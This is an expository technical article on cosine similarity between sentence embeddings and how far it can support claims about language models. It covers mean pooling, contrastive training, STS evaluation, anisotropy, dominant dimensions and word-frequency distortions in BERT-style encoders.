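# Cosine similarity between sentence embeddings as evidence about language models

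## What the cosine between two sentence embeddings measures

Cosine similarity is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two vectors, or lists of numbers, point in the same direction. In the study of language, the vectors usually represent texts. A neural network called an encoder turns each text into a vector, called a sentence embedding even when the text is a paragraph or a whole page, and the cosine between two embeddings serves as a measure of how similar the texts are. *Semantics at an Angle* (You, 2025) traces the measure to document retrieval in the 1970s, where the vectors held word counts and using the cosine meant that a long document did not count as different from a short one merely because it had more words.

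More recently, researchers have applied cosine similarity to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They embed a model's answers and treat high cosines between them as evidence that the model repeats itself, answers consistently in two languages, or gives two answers with the same meaning. Whether the cosine can support these conclusions depends on how it is produced.

### From two texts to one number

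*SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017) gives "The bird is bathing in the sink" and "Birdie is washing itself in the water basin" as an example of completely equivalent sentences. An encoder first splits each sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Many encoders descend from BERT, a Google network described in the paper *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and adds a marker token to the start of every text. It assigns each token a starting vector, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers that update each one with information from the tokens around it. The smaller version has twelve layers and produces a vector of 768 numbers for each token.

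The two sentences differ in their number of tokens, so their outputs are not yet comparable. Pooling reduces each set of token vectors to one vector. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, tried three ways of doing this: keeping only the vector of the marker token, taking the largest value in each position, and averaging. They made averaging, or mean pooling, their default, and it remains the usual choice. For a text with n tokens and token vectors x₁, …, xₙ, the embedding is

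(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n.

Three dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose text A has two tokens with output vectors (3, 0, 1) and (1, 2, 3). Their average is a = (2, 1, 2). Text B has (0, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 2), which average to b = (1, 2, 2). The cosine is the dot product of the two embeddings divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The dot product is 2×1 + 1×2 + 2×2 = 8. Each vector has length √9 = 3. The cosine is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89, an angle of about 27 degrees. A third text C, with embedding c = (2, 2, −1), has a cosine of 4/9, or about 0.44, with A.

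Many pipelines normalise each embedding by dividing it by its length, so that a becomes (2/3, 1/3, 2/3). Normalisation doesn't change the cosine between two embeddings, but it reduces the formula to a dot product. For vectors of length 1, the cosine also equals one minus half the squared Euclidean distance between them.

The cosine ignores the length of the embedding, so (4, 2, 4) would score the same as (2, 1, 2), although You cites work in which the length carries information, for instance about how informative a word is. Averaging the token vectors loses more information. Token vectors of (5, −1, 0) and (−1, 3, 4) also average to (2, 1, 2), so a text whose token vectors are quite unlike A's could have the same embedding. Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, checked how often something like this happens. They scored 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts from 0 to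 1, where a high score means that two texts have similar averages but differently spread token vectors. Plain BERT averaged 0.396, and GTE-base, an encoder built from BERT, averaged only 0.018. The problem seems to be small in most encoders built for comparing texts, but all-MiniLM-L12-v2 scored 0.313, higher than the network it came from.

### How encoders learn

BERT learned mainly by filling in gaps. Devlin and colleagues selected 15% of the tokens in each text, replaced most of them with a blank, and trained the network to predict the originals from the surrounding words. This training teaches a network a good deal about language, but it doesn't require the average of the network's token vectors to point the same way for two sentences with the same meaning. Devlin and colleagues also warned in a footnote that the marker token's vector is not a meaningful representation of a sentence without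 further training. *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models* (2026) points out that models trained to predict the next token, as chatbots are, have the same limitation.

Further training closes much of it, and the dominant method is contrastive training. Developers assemble pairs of texts that belong together. For each text, the network must give its partner a higher cosine than it gives to other texts, usually the rest of the batch it is processing. With s⁺ for the cosine with the partner and sⱼ for the cosine with each candidate j, partner included, the quantity to minimise is

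loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ) ]

where τ, the temperature, is a constant that the developers choose and that affects how widely the scores spread. The fraction approaches 1, and the loss 0, as the partner pulls ahead of the other candidates. Adding 0.3 to every cosine in the formula would multiply the top and the bottom of the fraction by the same factor and leave the loss where it was. Contrastive training thus works on the gaps between cosines. It does not attach a meaning to 0.8.

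The choice of training pairs determines which sentences count as "belonging together". *SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) describes two versions. In one, a sentence's partner was the same sentence, run through the network again with a different random tenth of the network's units switched off. The other used a collection in which people had written, for a given sentence, one statement that must be true if the sentence is true and one that must be false. The true statement was the partner, and the false one was an especially hard wrong candidate. Other developers use looser pairs. The survey *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists titles with their articles, posts with their comments, and questions with their answers. A question and its answer do not mean the same thing, but an encoder trained on such pairs may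 well give them a high cosine.

Current systems train on several kinds of text pair. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) describes three stages: broad contrastive training, training for search, and training on a mixture of tasks that includes semantic similarity.

### How researchers test encoders

The standard test is semantic textual similarity, or STS. People rate pairs of sentences from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 5 (equivalent), and researchers check whether the encoder's cosines agree with the ratings. The best-known collection, the STS Benchmark of Cer and colleagues, has 8,628 English pairs from news, image captions and forums. In the 2017 round, five crowd workers rated each pair and the organisers averaged their ratings.

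Cer and colleagues measured agreement by Pearson correlation, which is highest when scores and ratings lie on a straight line. Reimers and Gurevych considered Pearson badly suited to the task and used Spearman's rank correlation, which has since become the norm. To compute it, one ranks the pairs by human rating, ranks them again by cosine, and takes d, the difference between a pair's two ranks. Without ties,

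ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

for n pairs. The following table uses four pairs from the rating guide of Cer and colleagues, with invented cosines for three imaginary encoders.

| Pair | Human rating | Encoder P | Encoder Q | Encoder R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird in the sink / birdie in the basin | 5 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Boys on a couch playing video games / boys playing a video game | 4 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
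| Woman playing the violin / young lady enjoying the guitar | 1 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| Dog running through snow / racing driver in mud | 0 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| Spearman correlation | | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Encoder Q gets a perfect score although it gives a cosine of 0.93 to a sentence about a dog and one about a racing driver. Encoder R's cosines look far more sensible, but it loses a fifth of the score for ranking two pairs in the wrong order. Going back to Pearson correlation would not help much, because it is also unaffected by where a scale starts and how wide it is, and Q would still score 0.98. Even a perfect STS score therefore does not show that a particular cosine stands for a particular degree of similarity.

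How an encoder is trained affects its STS score. Reimers and Gurevych report Spearman correlations multiplied by 100 and averaged over seven datasets. With plain BERT, using the marker token's vector as the sentence embedding scored 29.2 and mean pooling scored 54.8. Both were below the 61.3 they got by averaging vectors from GloVe, an older technique that gives each word the same vector in every context. Their own encoder, trained on labelled sentence pairs with a classification task, scored 74.9. The two versions of Gao and colleagues' encoder later scored 76.3 and 81.6.

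This evidence has limits. The sentences are short, with yearly averages between about 9 and 14 words in the English training data, whereas a chatbot's answer may run to several paragraphs. Average human ratings can also hide disagreement. *Collective Human Opinions in Semantic Textual Similarity* (2023) collected fifteen new ratings per pair and found cases where an average of 1.7 or 2.4 concealed a standard deviation above 1. Performance on STS is also a poor guide to performance on other tasks. *MTEB* (Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues, 2022) compared 33 models and found that the stronger SimCSE encoder and MPNet were almost level on STS (79.1 and 80.3), but SimCSE scored 21.8 on finding relevant documents and MPNet scored 43.8.

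### Two uses in the study of language models

In most studies of a language model, the encoder is a separate, usually much smaller network. For example, in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 68 models and embedded them all with one public encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. This method needs only text, so it works for models whose internals are not public. But the similarity scores depend on which differences between the answers the encoder captures. If it does not capture some difference in meaning, the answers will look alike however far apart the models were on that point.

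The other use needs no outside encoder. A researcher with access to the evaluated model feeds it two texts, such as a question in English and the same question in Spanish, and compares its internal vectors for them. This cosine concerns how the model processes the texts, not what it writes in reply. Next-token training does not prepare these vectors for comparison by cosine, but researchers can still extract usable embeddings from them. *ReverseEOL* (2026) belongs to a line of work that does so without further training, and it uses STS as one of its tests. If developers add contrastive training, the vectors come from a different network. *Neurograf v1* (2026), which turns Romanian language models into encoders, updates the whole model during this training, so a cosine from the finished encoder is weak evidence about the original model.

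### Four kinds of claim

A cosine of 0.89 between A and B, against 0.44 between A and C, supports the ranking claim that A is closer to B than to C. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) makes a ranking claim about 25 language models that each answered the same open-ended queries 50 times. The 50 most similar answers to a query came from about eight models on average, whereas they would all have come from one model if every model had its own distinct way of answering. Ranking claims have the best support because they require only that the encoder put pairs in the right order, which Spearman correlation tests. But STS pairs range from equivalent to unrelated, while answers to one query are all on the same subject. Pairs of such answers are harder to rank, and a good correlation across STS pairs does not guarantee that an encoder ranks them correctly.

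Calling a model's answers "0.8 similar" requires a scale with known ends, which the raw cosine lacks. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, found that randomly paired Reddit comments averaged 0.924 with one encoder, 0.520 with another and 0.111 with a third, so 0.8 could be below chance or far above it. The cosine therefore needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline is open to dispute. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the earlier Artificial Hivemind paper used answers to unrelated prompts as its baseline, which they consider too easy a standard.

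Claims about differences between groups usually rest on the mean pairwise cosine, H, the average over all pairs in a set of texts. For n embeddings of length 1 with sum s, Liu and Shu give the shortcut

H = (s · s − n) / (n(n − 1)).

For texts A, B and C the three cosines are 8/9, 4/9 and 4/9, and H is 0.59. In an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, which Liu and Shu discuss, writers who received suggestions from a language model produced stories more similar to one another than those of writers without help. If an encoder's scores are all too high by the same amount, a comparison like this is unaffected, because the excess cancels when one group's score is subtracted from the other's. But a second difference between the groups would distort the comparison if it also affected the cosine. Assigning writers at random does not remove that risk, since the suggestions might change the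 length or style of the stories as well as their content.

Patel and colleagues grouped models released between March 2023 and July 2026 into nine periods and measured the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between answers from different providers' models. On a task that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On a broader set of prompts, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. They repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different models representing each provider, and the slope was negative every time, which is good evidence that the fall does not depend on which models they picked. Reading the fall as a convergence of ideas also requires assuming that nothing else about the answers changed over those three years in a way that affects their embeddings. Resampling the models cannot test this assumption because every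 run uses the same encoder and the same texts, and Patel and colleagues leave checks on response length to future work.

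## Anisotropy: why unrelated texts can score high

If embeddings pointed in all directions equally often, two unrelated texts would have a cosine close to 0. Two directions picked at random in 768 dimensions are almost at right angles, with a cosine rarely more than about 0.07 from zero. Real embeddings often cluster in some directions and leave others nearly empty, which researchers call anisotropy. It explains the average cosine of 0.924, an angle of about 22 degrees, that Liu and Shu found between randomly paired Reddit comments.

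### The shared part of an embedding

Suppose that every embedding in a collection has length 1 and is the sum of two pieces: a shared part, which is the same vector for every text, and an individual part at right angles to it. Let a now stand for the squared length of the shared part. By Pythagoras, the individual part has squared length 1 − a. In the dot product of two such embeddings, the shared parts contribute a. The products of one text's shared part with the other's individual part are zero, because the two are at right angles. The individual parts contribute 1 − a times r, the cosine between them. Hence

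cosine = a + (1 − a)r.

If the shared part is large (a = 0.9), two texts whose individual parts have a cosine of r = 0.5 score 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, while an unrelated pair (r = 0) scores 0.90. If the shared part is small (a = 0.1), the scores are 0.55 and 0.10. The gap between the related and unrelated pairs is 0.05 in the first case and 0.45 in the second, even though the texts are equally related in both.

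With a = 0.9, every embedding lies about 18 degrees from the shared direction, which is why papers describe the embeddings as lying in a "narrow cone". The phrase makes the situation sound worse than it is, because the individual parts still have 767 dimensions to spread over, and anyone who knows a can recover r as (cosine − a)/(1 − a), which gives 0.5 in both examples. If the shared part is exactly the same size in every text, it narrows the range of cosines but doesn't change the ranking of pairs.

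The ranking suffers when the size of the shared part differs from text to text. For two texts with shared parts of squared length a₁ and a₂, the formula becomes

cosine = √(a₁a₂) + √((1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)) r.

Two unrelated texts that both have a = 0.95 then score 0.95, the same as the related pair with a = 0.9. In the space with the smaller shared part, the same increase of 0.05 raises an unrelated pair's score from 0.10 to 0.15, still far below the related pair's 0.55. A large shared part therefore makes the cosine sensitive to anything that moves texts a little closer to the common direction. Liu and Shu show that text length can do this.

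### What the mean pairwise cosine picks up

The shared part also dominates H, the mean pairwise cosine. Writing m for the average of the n embeddings, so that their sum s equals nm, turns the shortcut from the previous section into

H = ‖m‖² − (1 − ‖m‖²)/(n − 1).

For the three texts A, B and C, the squared length of the average is 0.73 and H is 0.59, so the second term matters. That term shrinks quickly as the set grows. Liu and Shu sampled up to 3,000 comments for each group and month, and at that size the term is at most 0.0003, so H is practically equal to the squared length of the average vector. Averaging largely cancels individual parts that point in many directions, while the shared part remains, so H is close to a in a large and varied collection. The random-pair baseline estimates H from a sample of pairs.

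Liu and Shu's figure of 0.924 came from averaged token vectors of DeBERTa-v3-base, a descendant of BERT that was not trained to compare texts. The other two encoders, BGE-base and all-mpnet-base-v2, were trained to do so.

Liu and Shu then split H into contributions from principal directions, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the embeddings' squared length lies along each. The contributions sum exactly to H, and the first direction accounts for almost all of it.

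| Encoder | Random-pair baseline | Squared length along the first direction | Share of H from the first direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.924 | 92.5% | 99.9% |
| BGE | 0.520 | 52.5% | 99.4% |
| mpnet | 0.111 | 12.6% | 94.4% |

The baselines nearly equal the squared lengths, as expected if the first direction is the shared one. The last column is high even for mpnet, which has plenty of room for individual differences, because some texts have positive values along the other directions and others have negative ones, and these cancel in the average over all pairs. A large share of H in one direction therefore comes from averaging over a varied collection and is not a sign of a bad encoder. It also means that a change in H is mostly a change in how strongly the texts share that direction.

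That direction can reflect something the texts really share. The Reddit comments all come from two political forums, and a good encoder should represent their common subject. When Liu and Shu tested answers from eight Stack Exchange sites, on topics from Unix to philosophy, mpnet's baseline fell from 0.111 to 0.02, which suggests that much of the original baseline came from the shared subject of politics. BGE's baseline fell only to 0.48 and DeBERTa's was 0.93, so most of the shared part seems to come from the encoder in these two cases.

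### From word vectors to whole networks

The narrow cone first drew attention in word vectors. Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, trained a network to translate from English to German and examined its word vectors. (The SimCSE paper is by a different Gao.) The network used these vectors both to read in words and to score each candidate for the next word, by taking the dot product of the candidate's vector with an internal state that represented the context. Nearly all cosines between the word vectors were positive, whereas vectors from Word2Vec, an older method similar to GloVe, spread out on all sides of the origin.

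Gao and colleagues start their explanation with a single training step. The vector of the correct next word moves towards the current internal state, h, and the vectors of all other words move away from it, each in proportion to the probability p that the network wrongly gave that word. A word that is never the correct answer therefore moves by minus the sum of p·h over all contexts. Rare words are nearly in this position, so they all receive almost the same pushes and drift together. Gao and colleagues proved that a direction leading away from every internal state exists exactly when no weighted average of the states equals zero, and they argue that layer normalisation, a standard component of these networks, makes this likely. When they added a penalty for high cosines between word vectors, translation quality rose by about one point of BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations,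 so the crowding had probably been making translations worse.

However, a sentence embedding is built from the outputs of later layers, and crowded word vectors at the input need not produce crowded outputs. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the average cosine between 1,000 randomly drawn word occurrences at every layer of BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an earlier network of a different design, using sentences from the STS collections. The average was above zero in every layer except ELMo's input layer, which ignores context. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 from the second layer to the eighth, then rose to almost 1 in the twelfth and last layer.

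Ethayarajh concluded from this that any cosine score has to be compared with the average cosine between random words, and subtracted that baseline from each score. For example, an average cosine of 0.95 between a word's vectors in different sentences suggests that the vector barely changes with context only if random words score much lower. If random words average 0.99, the word's own vectors differ more from each other than the vectors of unrelated words do.

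Subtracting a from the formula leaves (1 − a)r, so the squeezing remains. In the examples above, an r of 0.5 would become 0.05 or 0.45. This affects one of the paper's conclusions. Ethayarajh reports that words in GPT-2's last layer are almost maximally specific to their context, because the adjusted similarity of a word to itself is close to zero there. But a cosine cannot exceed 1, so when the baseline is near 1, the adjusted value has to be close to zero regardless of how context-specific the words are.

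### A few dominating dimensions

The cosine is a sum over dimensions, so we can calculate how much each one contributes. For texts A and B of the previous section, the three dimensions contribute 2/9, 2/9 and 4/9 to the total of 8/9. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) calculated these contributions for 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, in every layer of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. Each network has 768 dimensions, so an even split would give each dimension 0.13% of the average cosine. In two of XLNet's layers, a single dimension contributed more than 99%. In GPT-2's last layer, three dimensions together contributed about 97%. The paper calls these "rogue dimensions" and concludes that anisotropy comes from a few dimensions and is not a property of the space as a whole.

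A dimension with a large but constant value would not harm ranking, since it would only enlarge the shared part. Timkey and van Schijndel tested for this by deleting the dimensions that contributed most and correlating the new cosines with the old ones. If the deleted values had been constant, the correlation would have stayed high. After one deletion in XLNet's last layer, the new cosines explained only 3% of the variance in the originals. In BERT's next-to-last layer, the figure was 5%. In GPT-2's last layer, it was 82% after one deletion and 23% after three. For Word2Vec, it was above 99%. In the later layers of XLNet, BERT and GPT-2, then, a few dimensions determined which tokens looked alike.

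The cosine would still describe the networks fairly if they relied mainly on the same few coordinates themselves. To test whether they do, Timkey and van Schijndel set one dimension at a time to zero in each of the last four layers and measured how much the network's predicted word probabilities changed, averaged over 10,000 predictions. Removing the dimension that dominates the cosine in XLNet had almost no effect on its predictions, and the same was true of GPT-2's three dominant dimensions. The mismatch was milder in BERT. Dominant dimensions often affected predictions more than ordinary ones, but far less than their weight in the cosine would suggest. They responded strongly to full stops and to a token's position in the text. In most layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, any two tokens that came first in their texts had a cosine above 0.99.

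This is the strongest evidence that the cosine between a network's raw vectors can be misleading about the network. It covers only single-token vectors from four small models from 2018 and 2019. Mean pooling does not fix the problem, because averaging keeps what the token vectors share and cancels part of what distinguishes them. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) found an average cosine of 0.996 between mean-pooled GPT-2 embeddings of random sentences.

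### Is anisotropy inherent to transformers?

BERT, GPT-2 and today's language models are all transformers, networks built around self-attention. Self-attention computes a query vector and a key vector for each token. The dot product of one token's query with another's key determines how much information passes between them. Ethayarajh suspected that anisotropy was inherent to making a word's representation depend on its context, or at least a by-product of it. Gao and colleagues attribute it to the long tail of rare words.

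Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) tried to distinguish between these explanations in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*. If rare words were the only cause, networks that read characters or bytes should be largely unaffected, because their vocabularies have no long tail of rare words. But all the character-based networks they tried were clearly anisotropic in at least one layer, and those that also predicted characters or bytes tended to be more anisotropic. Three families of speech networks had average cosines of at least 0.2 in every layer. Most image networks without self-attention were close to isotropic (evenly spread).

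Godey and colleagues also propose a mechanism. They added the same vector to all the inputs of an untrained layer with BERT's design. The larger this vector was, the more sharply attention concentrated on a few tokens. They then followed BERT models through training and saw the average query and the average key line up, in the same or opposite directions, while attention grew sharper. Sharp attention requires large dot products, which long, aligned vectors produce. On this view, the network acquires a shared part because it helps sharpen attention.

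There is also evidence that self-attention is not the whole cause. It comes from weight tying, which means using one set of word vectors for both input and output, as the translation network of Gao and colleagues does. If self-attention were the whole cause, tying should make no difference. But *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that Machina and Mercer (2024) found evidence that the Pythia language models, which keep the two sets separate, are less anisotropic than models that tie them. Lopardo and colleagues also compared the tied word vectors of one small language model with the vectors of its untied sister model. After a linear alignment, the average cosine was 0.72 with the output vectors and 0.53 with the input vectors. This fits the rare-word account, because tied vectors are shaped mainly by their role as output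 vectors, and it is in that role that rare words are pushed in a common direction.

Calling anisotropy "inherent" looks too strong. Godey and colleagues found one image transformer, MiT, that was isotropic and another, ViT, with low cosines throughout, and they acknowledge that their correlations don't prove that sharp attention needs anisotropy. Untied models can be anisotropic too. Parupudi measured an average cosine of 0.58 between random sentences with one of them, a Pythia model. Several causes probably add up, in proportions that depend on the model. Among six modern language models, *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) found GPT-OSS-120B to be about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic model.

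### Does it do harm?

Whether anisotropy is a problem depends on what the vectors are used for. It may be neutral or even useful for the network's own processing. Godey and colleagues argue that it helps by making sharp attention possible. They also cite work suggesting that it may not hurt the quality of representations, including a 2023 case study of text clustering by Mira Ait-Saada and Mohamed Nadif. A perfectly even spread is not obviously desirable, because texts on the same topic should sit close together, and embeddings grouped this way are by definition unevenly spread. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) makes this point in a summary of recent work. It adds that some earlier conclusions depended on fragile measures of isotropy, and that training which deliberately shapes the geometry sometimes does better with more anisotropy.

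The cosine may still be unreliable on such vectors. A classifier or a later layer can learn to ignore a dominating dimension, but the cosine cannot, because its weights are fixed. Parupudi compared the cosine with eighteen other similarity measures, using nineteen encoders and seven collections of rated or labelled sentence pairs. One of these measures compares only the rank order of the values within each embedding, so a gigantic value counts only as the largest. Parupudi called an encoder crowded if a single dimension held more than 1% of the variance of its embeddings. On the nine crowded encoders, the rank measure beat the cosine by 0.053 in Spearman correlation with the human labels. On the other ten, the best alternative gained only 0.001.

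The term "anisotropy" covers both a large shared part, which raises the baseline, and a concentration of variance in a few dimensions, which can distort the ranking. The two can be distinguished because variance is computed from differences to the average, so a constant shared part does not affect it. Across the nineteen encoders, the advantage of the best alternative over the cosine correlated at 0.95 with the share of variance in the top dimension, but at only 0.69 with the random-pair baseline. Without GPT-2, an extreme case, the first correlation falls to 0.91.

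Parupudi also removed the ten leading directions from each encoder's embeddings. On the crowded encoders, this raised the cosine's average correlation with the labels from 0.324 to 0.417, while removing ten random directions changed little. The leading directions therefore cause only part of the gap between these encoders and the well-spread ones, where the correlation averaged 0.602. Most of the crowded encoders had also never been trained to compare texts, which correcting the geometry cannot fix.

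### Encoders trained to compare texts

Most studies that embed a model's answers use encoders with contrastive training, for which anisotropy is less of a problem. The table gives Parupudi's figures for eight of the nineteen encoders.

| Encoder | Contrastive training | Random-pair baseline | Variance in the top dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | no | 0.996 | 41.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | no | 0.572 | 15.0% |
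| BERT-base | no | 0.549 | 1.5% |
| E5-Mistral-7B | yes | 0.406 | 2.6% |
| E5-large | yes | 0.696 | 0.2% |
| BGE-base | yes | 0.316 | 0.3% |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | yes | 0.018 | 0.4% |
| all-mpnet-base | yes | 0.016 | 0.3% |

E5-large has a higher baseline than BERT, but no single dimension dominates its embeddings, and cosine works as well on them as any alternative. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, found that the smaller E5-base also produces high cosines and still ranks pairs well. E5-base gave 82.6% of the STS Benchmark test pairs a cosine of at least 0.8, compared with 17.5% for all-mpnet-base-v2, yet it ranked the pairs slightly better, with a Spearman correlation of 0.864 against 0.813.

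A high baseline can remain after contrastive training because the loss depends only on the gaps between cosines. Tacheny notes that, in theory, this training spreads embeddings evenly over all directions in the limit. In practice, small gaps can be enough to make the loss low, even if all the scores stay high. E5's training, for example, used a temperature of 0.01, at which a lead of 0.05 gives the correct partner e⁵, or about 150, times the weight of a wrong candidate.

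Knowing whether a model had contrastive training does not reliably show how evenly its embeddings' variance is spread. E5-Mistral-7B had contrastive training, but its variance is concentrated enough for the rank measure to outperform cosine similarity, while multilingual BERT's variance is well spread without such training. Parupudi's list does not include encoders built on the language models of 2025 and 2026, so researchers have to measure the geometry of those encoders themselves, which requires only a sample of embeddings.

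Patel and colleagues used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which has a low baseline cosine for unrelated texts. Crowding in the encoder therefore can't by itself explain the average cosines of 0.5 to 0.6 they found between different providers' answers, though the answers' common subject may account for a good part of them.

A baseline published for one collection of texts does not carry over to another. BGE-base averaged 0.316 on Parupudi's short sentences, 0.48 on Stack Exchange answers and 0.520 on Reddit comments, so a score of 0.5 from this encoder would be well above the average for Parupudi's sentences but slightly below the average for the Reddit comments.

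## Word frequency and generic wording

How often a word appeared in an encoder's training data affects the cosines of its vectors. The best evidence for this comes from single words in BERT, where common words get cosines that are too low. Common wording can have the opposite effect in whole texts, because a text made up almost entirely of it tends to have an embedding near the average, and therefore a fairly high cosine with any other text.

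### Frequent words in BERT

In BERT, a word has a different vector in every sentence. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) asked in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* whether the cosine between two of a word's vectors depends on how common the word is. They estimated word frequencies from Wikipedia and a collection of books, which approximate BERT's training data.

Zhou and colleagues' first dataset, Word-in-Context, has 5,428 pairs of sentences that share a word, each labeled for whether the word means the same in both. "Avoid" has the same meaning in "I try to avoid the company of gamblers" and "We avoided the ball", but "carry" has different meanings when someone carries camping gear and when sound carries over water. They ran separate regressions for the two labels to avoid mistaking a difference in meaning for an effect of frequency. Each doubling of a word's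 frequency was associated with a cosine 0.011 lower when the meanings matched and 0.014 lower when they differed. After controlling for the number of dictionary senses, whether the word had the same form in both sentences, and whether it was a noun or a verb, the decreases were 0.010 and 0.013. A thousandfold difference in frequency is about ten doublings, so the more common word's expected cosine is about 0.1 lower.

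A gap of 0.1 matters a great deal with a fixed cut-off. A cut-off of 0.8 reproduced the labels best, matching 66% of them on held-out pairs. According to the fitted lines, the average same-meaning pair falls below 0.8 for words with more than about half a million occurrences, and the average different-meaning pair is above 0.8 for words with fewer than about 16,000. Among the tenth of pairs with the most frequent words, 54% were labelled as having the same meaning, but only 25% scored above the cut-off.

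The labels are coarse, so the second dataset was a useful check. In it, crowd workers rated how similar two words are in context on a scale from 1 to 10, and some pairs were different words, such as "dance" and "sing". Among pairs with equal ratings, doubling the frequency still lowered the cosine by 0.018 for two uses of the same word and by 0.008 for two different words. But frequency hardly helped to predict the ratings. A regression on the cosine, the number of senses and whether the words were the same explained 44.3% of the variance, and adding frequency raised this to 44.6%. Frequency therefore seems to distort results mainly when a study compares very common words with rare ones or relies on a cosine cut-off.

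### Why the cosines are lower

Zhou and colleagues suspected that the vectors of a frequent word occupy a larger region of the embedding space. For each of 39,621 words, they took ten vectors and computed the radius of the smallest sphere containing them. The radius correlated with log frequency at 0.62. Frequent words also tend to have more senses, but among the words of the first dataset, frequency alone explained 48% of the variance in the radius, number of senses alone explained 45%, and the two together explained 58%.

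They give a formal argument in two dimensions. Seen from the origin, a circle with radius r and its centre at distance c covers an angle of 2 arcsin(r/c). With c = 10, a circle of radius 2 containing a less frequent word's vectors covers 23 degrees, and a circle of radius 5 containing a frequent word's vectors covers 60. Suppose another word's vector points along the edge of this angle, and people consider two uses similar if their vectors are up to 26 degrees apart, a cosine of about 0.9. Every vector in the small circle is then within the cut-off, but less than half of the angle covered by the large circle is. If the vectors are distributed the same way in both circles, more of the frequent word's uses have a cosine below the cut-off.

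However, the angle depends on r/c, so a region can grow without covering a wider angle if it also moves away from the origin. This may well happen in BERT, since Wannasuphoprasit, Zhou and Bollegala (2023) found in *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting* that more frequent words tend to have longer average vectors. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that their argument doesn't explain why a frequent word has lower cosines with itself.

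*Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021), an earlier study by the same group, suggests an explanation. The researchers inserted each of 500 words into the same set of sentences and trained a classifier to identify the sentence from the word's vector alone. The classifier was wrong in 4.5% of cases for words that occurred fewer than 1,000 times in the language model's training data, but in less than 0.07% for words that occurred more than 100,000 times. A frequent word's vector apparently contains more information about its surroundings, so its vectors in two different sentences are further apart even if the word means the same in both.

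The earlier study also found errors in the other direction. People rated the similarity of "alcohol" and "chemistry", whose vectors occupy small regions, at 3.6 out of 10, while their cosine predicted 5.8. For "eliminate" and "out", whose regions are large, people gave 4.4 and the cosine predicted 0.76. These errors correlated with region size at 0.24 to 0.42, but with frequency at only 0.10 to 0.20, so frequency explains only part of them. Such effects can distort comparisons between country names. Even in identical sentences, the name of a North American country had a cosine of at least 0.7 with five other country names on average, and that of a South American country with 31. Multilingual BERT, which was trained on Wikipedia articles in 104 more languages, showed a similar pattern.

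### A proposed correction

Wannasuphoprasit and colleagues blame the longer vectors of frequent words, and they correct the cosine with a factor for each word's frequency f:

adjusted cosine = cos(x, y) / (α(fₓ) α(f_y)), with α(f) = 1 + m(b − log f).

They chose m and b to reproduce the Word-in-Context labels, with separate values for function words such as "the". For other words, m is 0.00427 and b is 4.821. With natural logarithms, a word that occurs a million times has an α of 0.96. A cosine of 0.52 between two of its uses then becomes 0.56, which is above their cut-off of 0.545.

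Their explanation is doubtful, because the cosine ignores the length of the vectors. In effect, the formula just raises the scores of frequent words. With this change, the cosine identified 84% of same-meaning pairs, up from 75%, but the share of pairs correctly classified as "same meaning" fell from 64% to 61% of all pairs given that label. The test covered one dataset and one model. The link between frequency and length also isn't universal, since *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* cites work in which frequent tokens have shorter input vectors than rare ones.

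### What carries over to whole sentences

A sentence embedding combines the vectors of frequent and rare words, and the encoder may weight them unequally. Before BERT, developers often set these weights by hand. One natural choice is −log₂ P(w), where P(w) is the word's share of all words in ordinary text. *Zipfian Whitening* (Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues, 2024) puts this share at about 0.059 for "the" and 0.000000035 for "isotropy", which gives weights of about 4 and 25.

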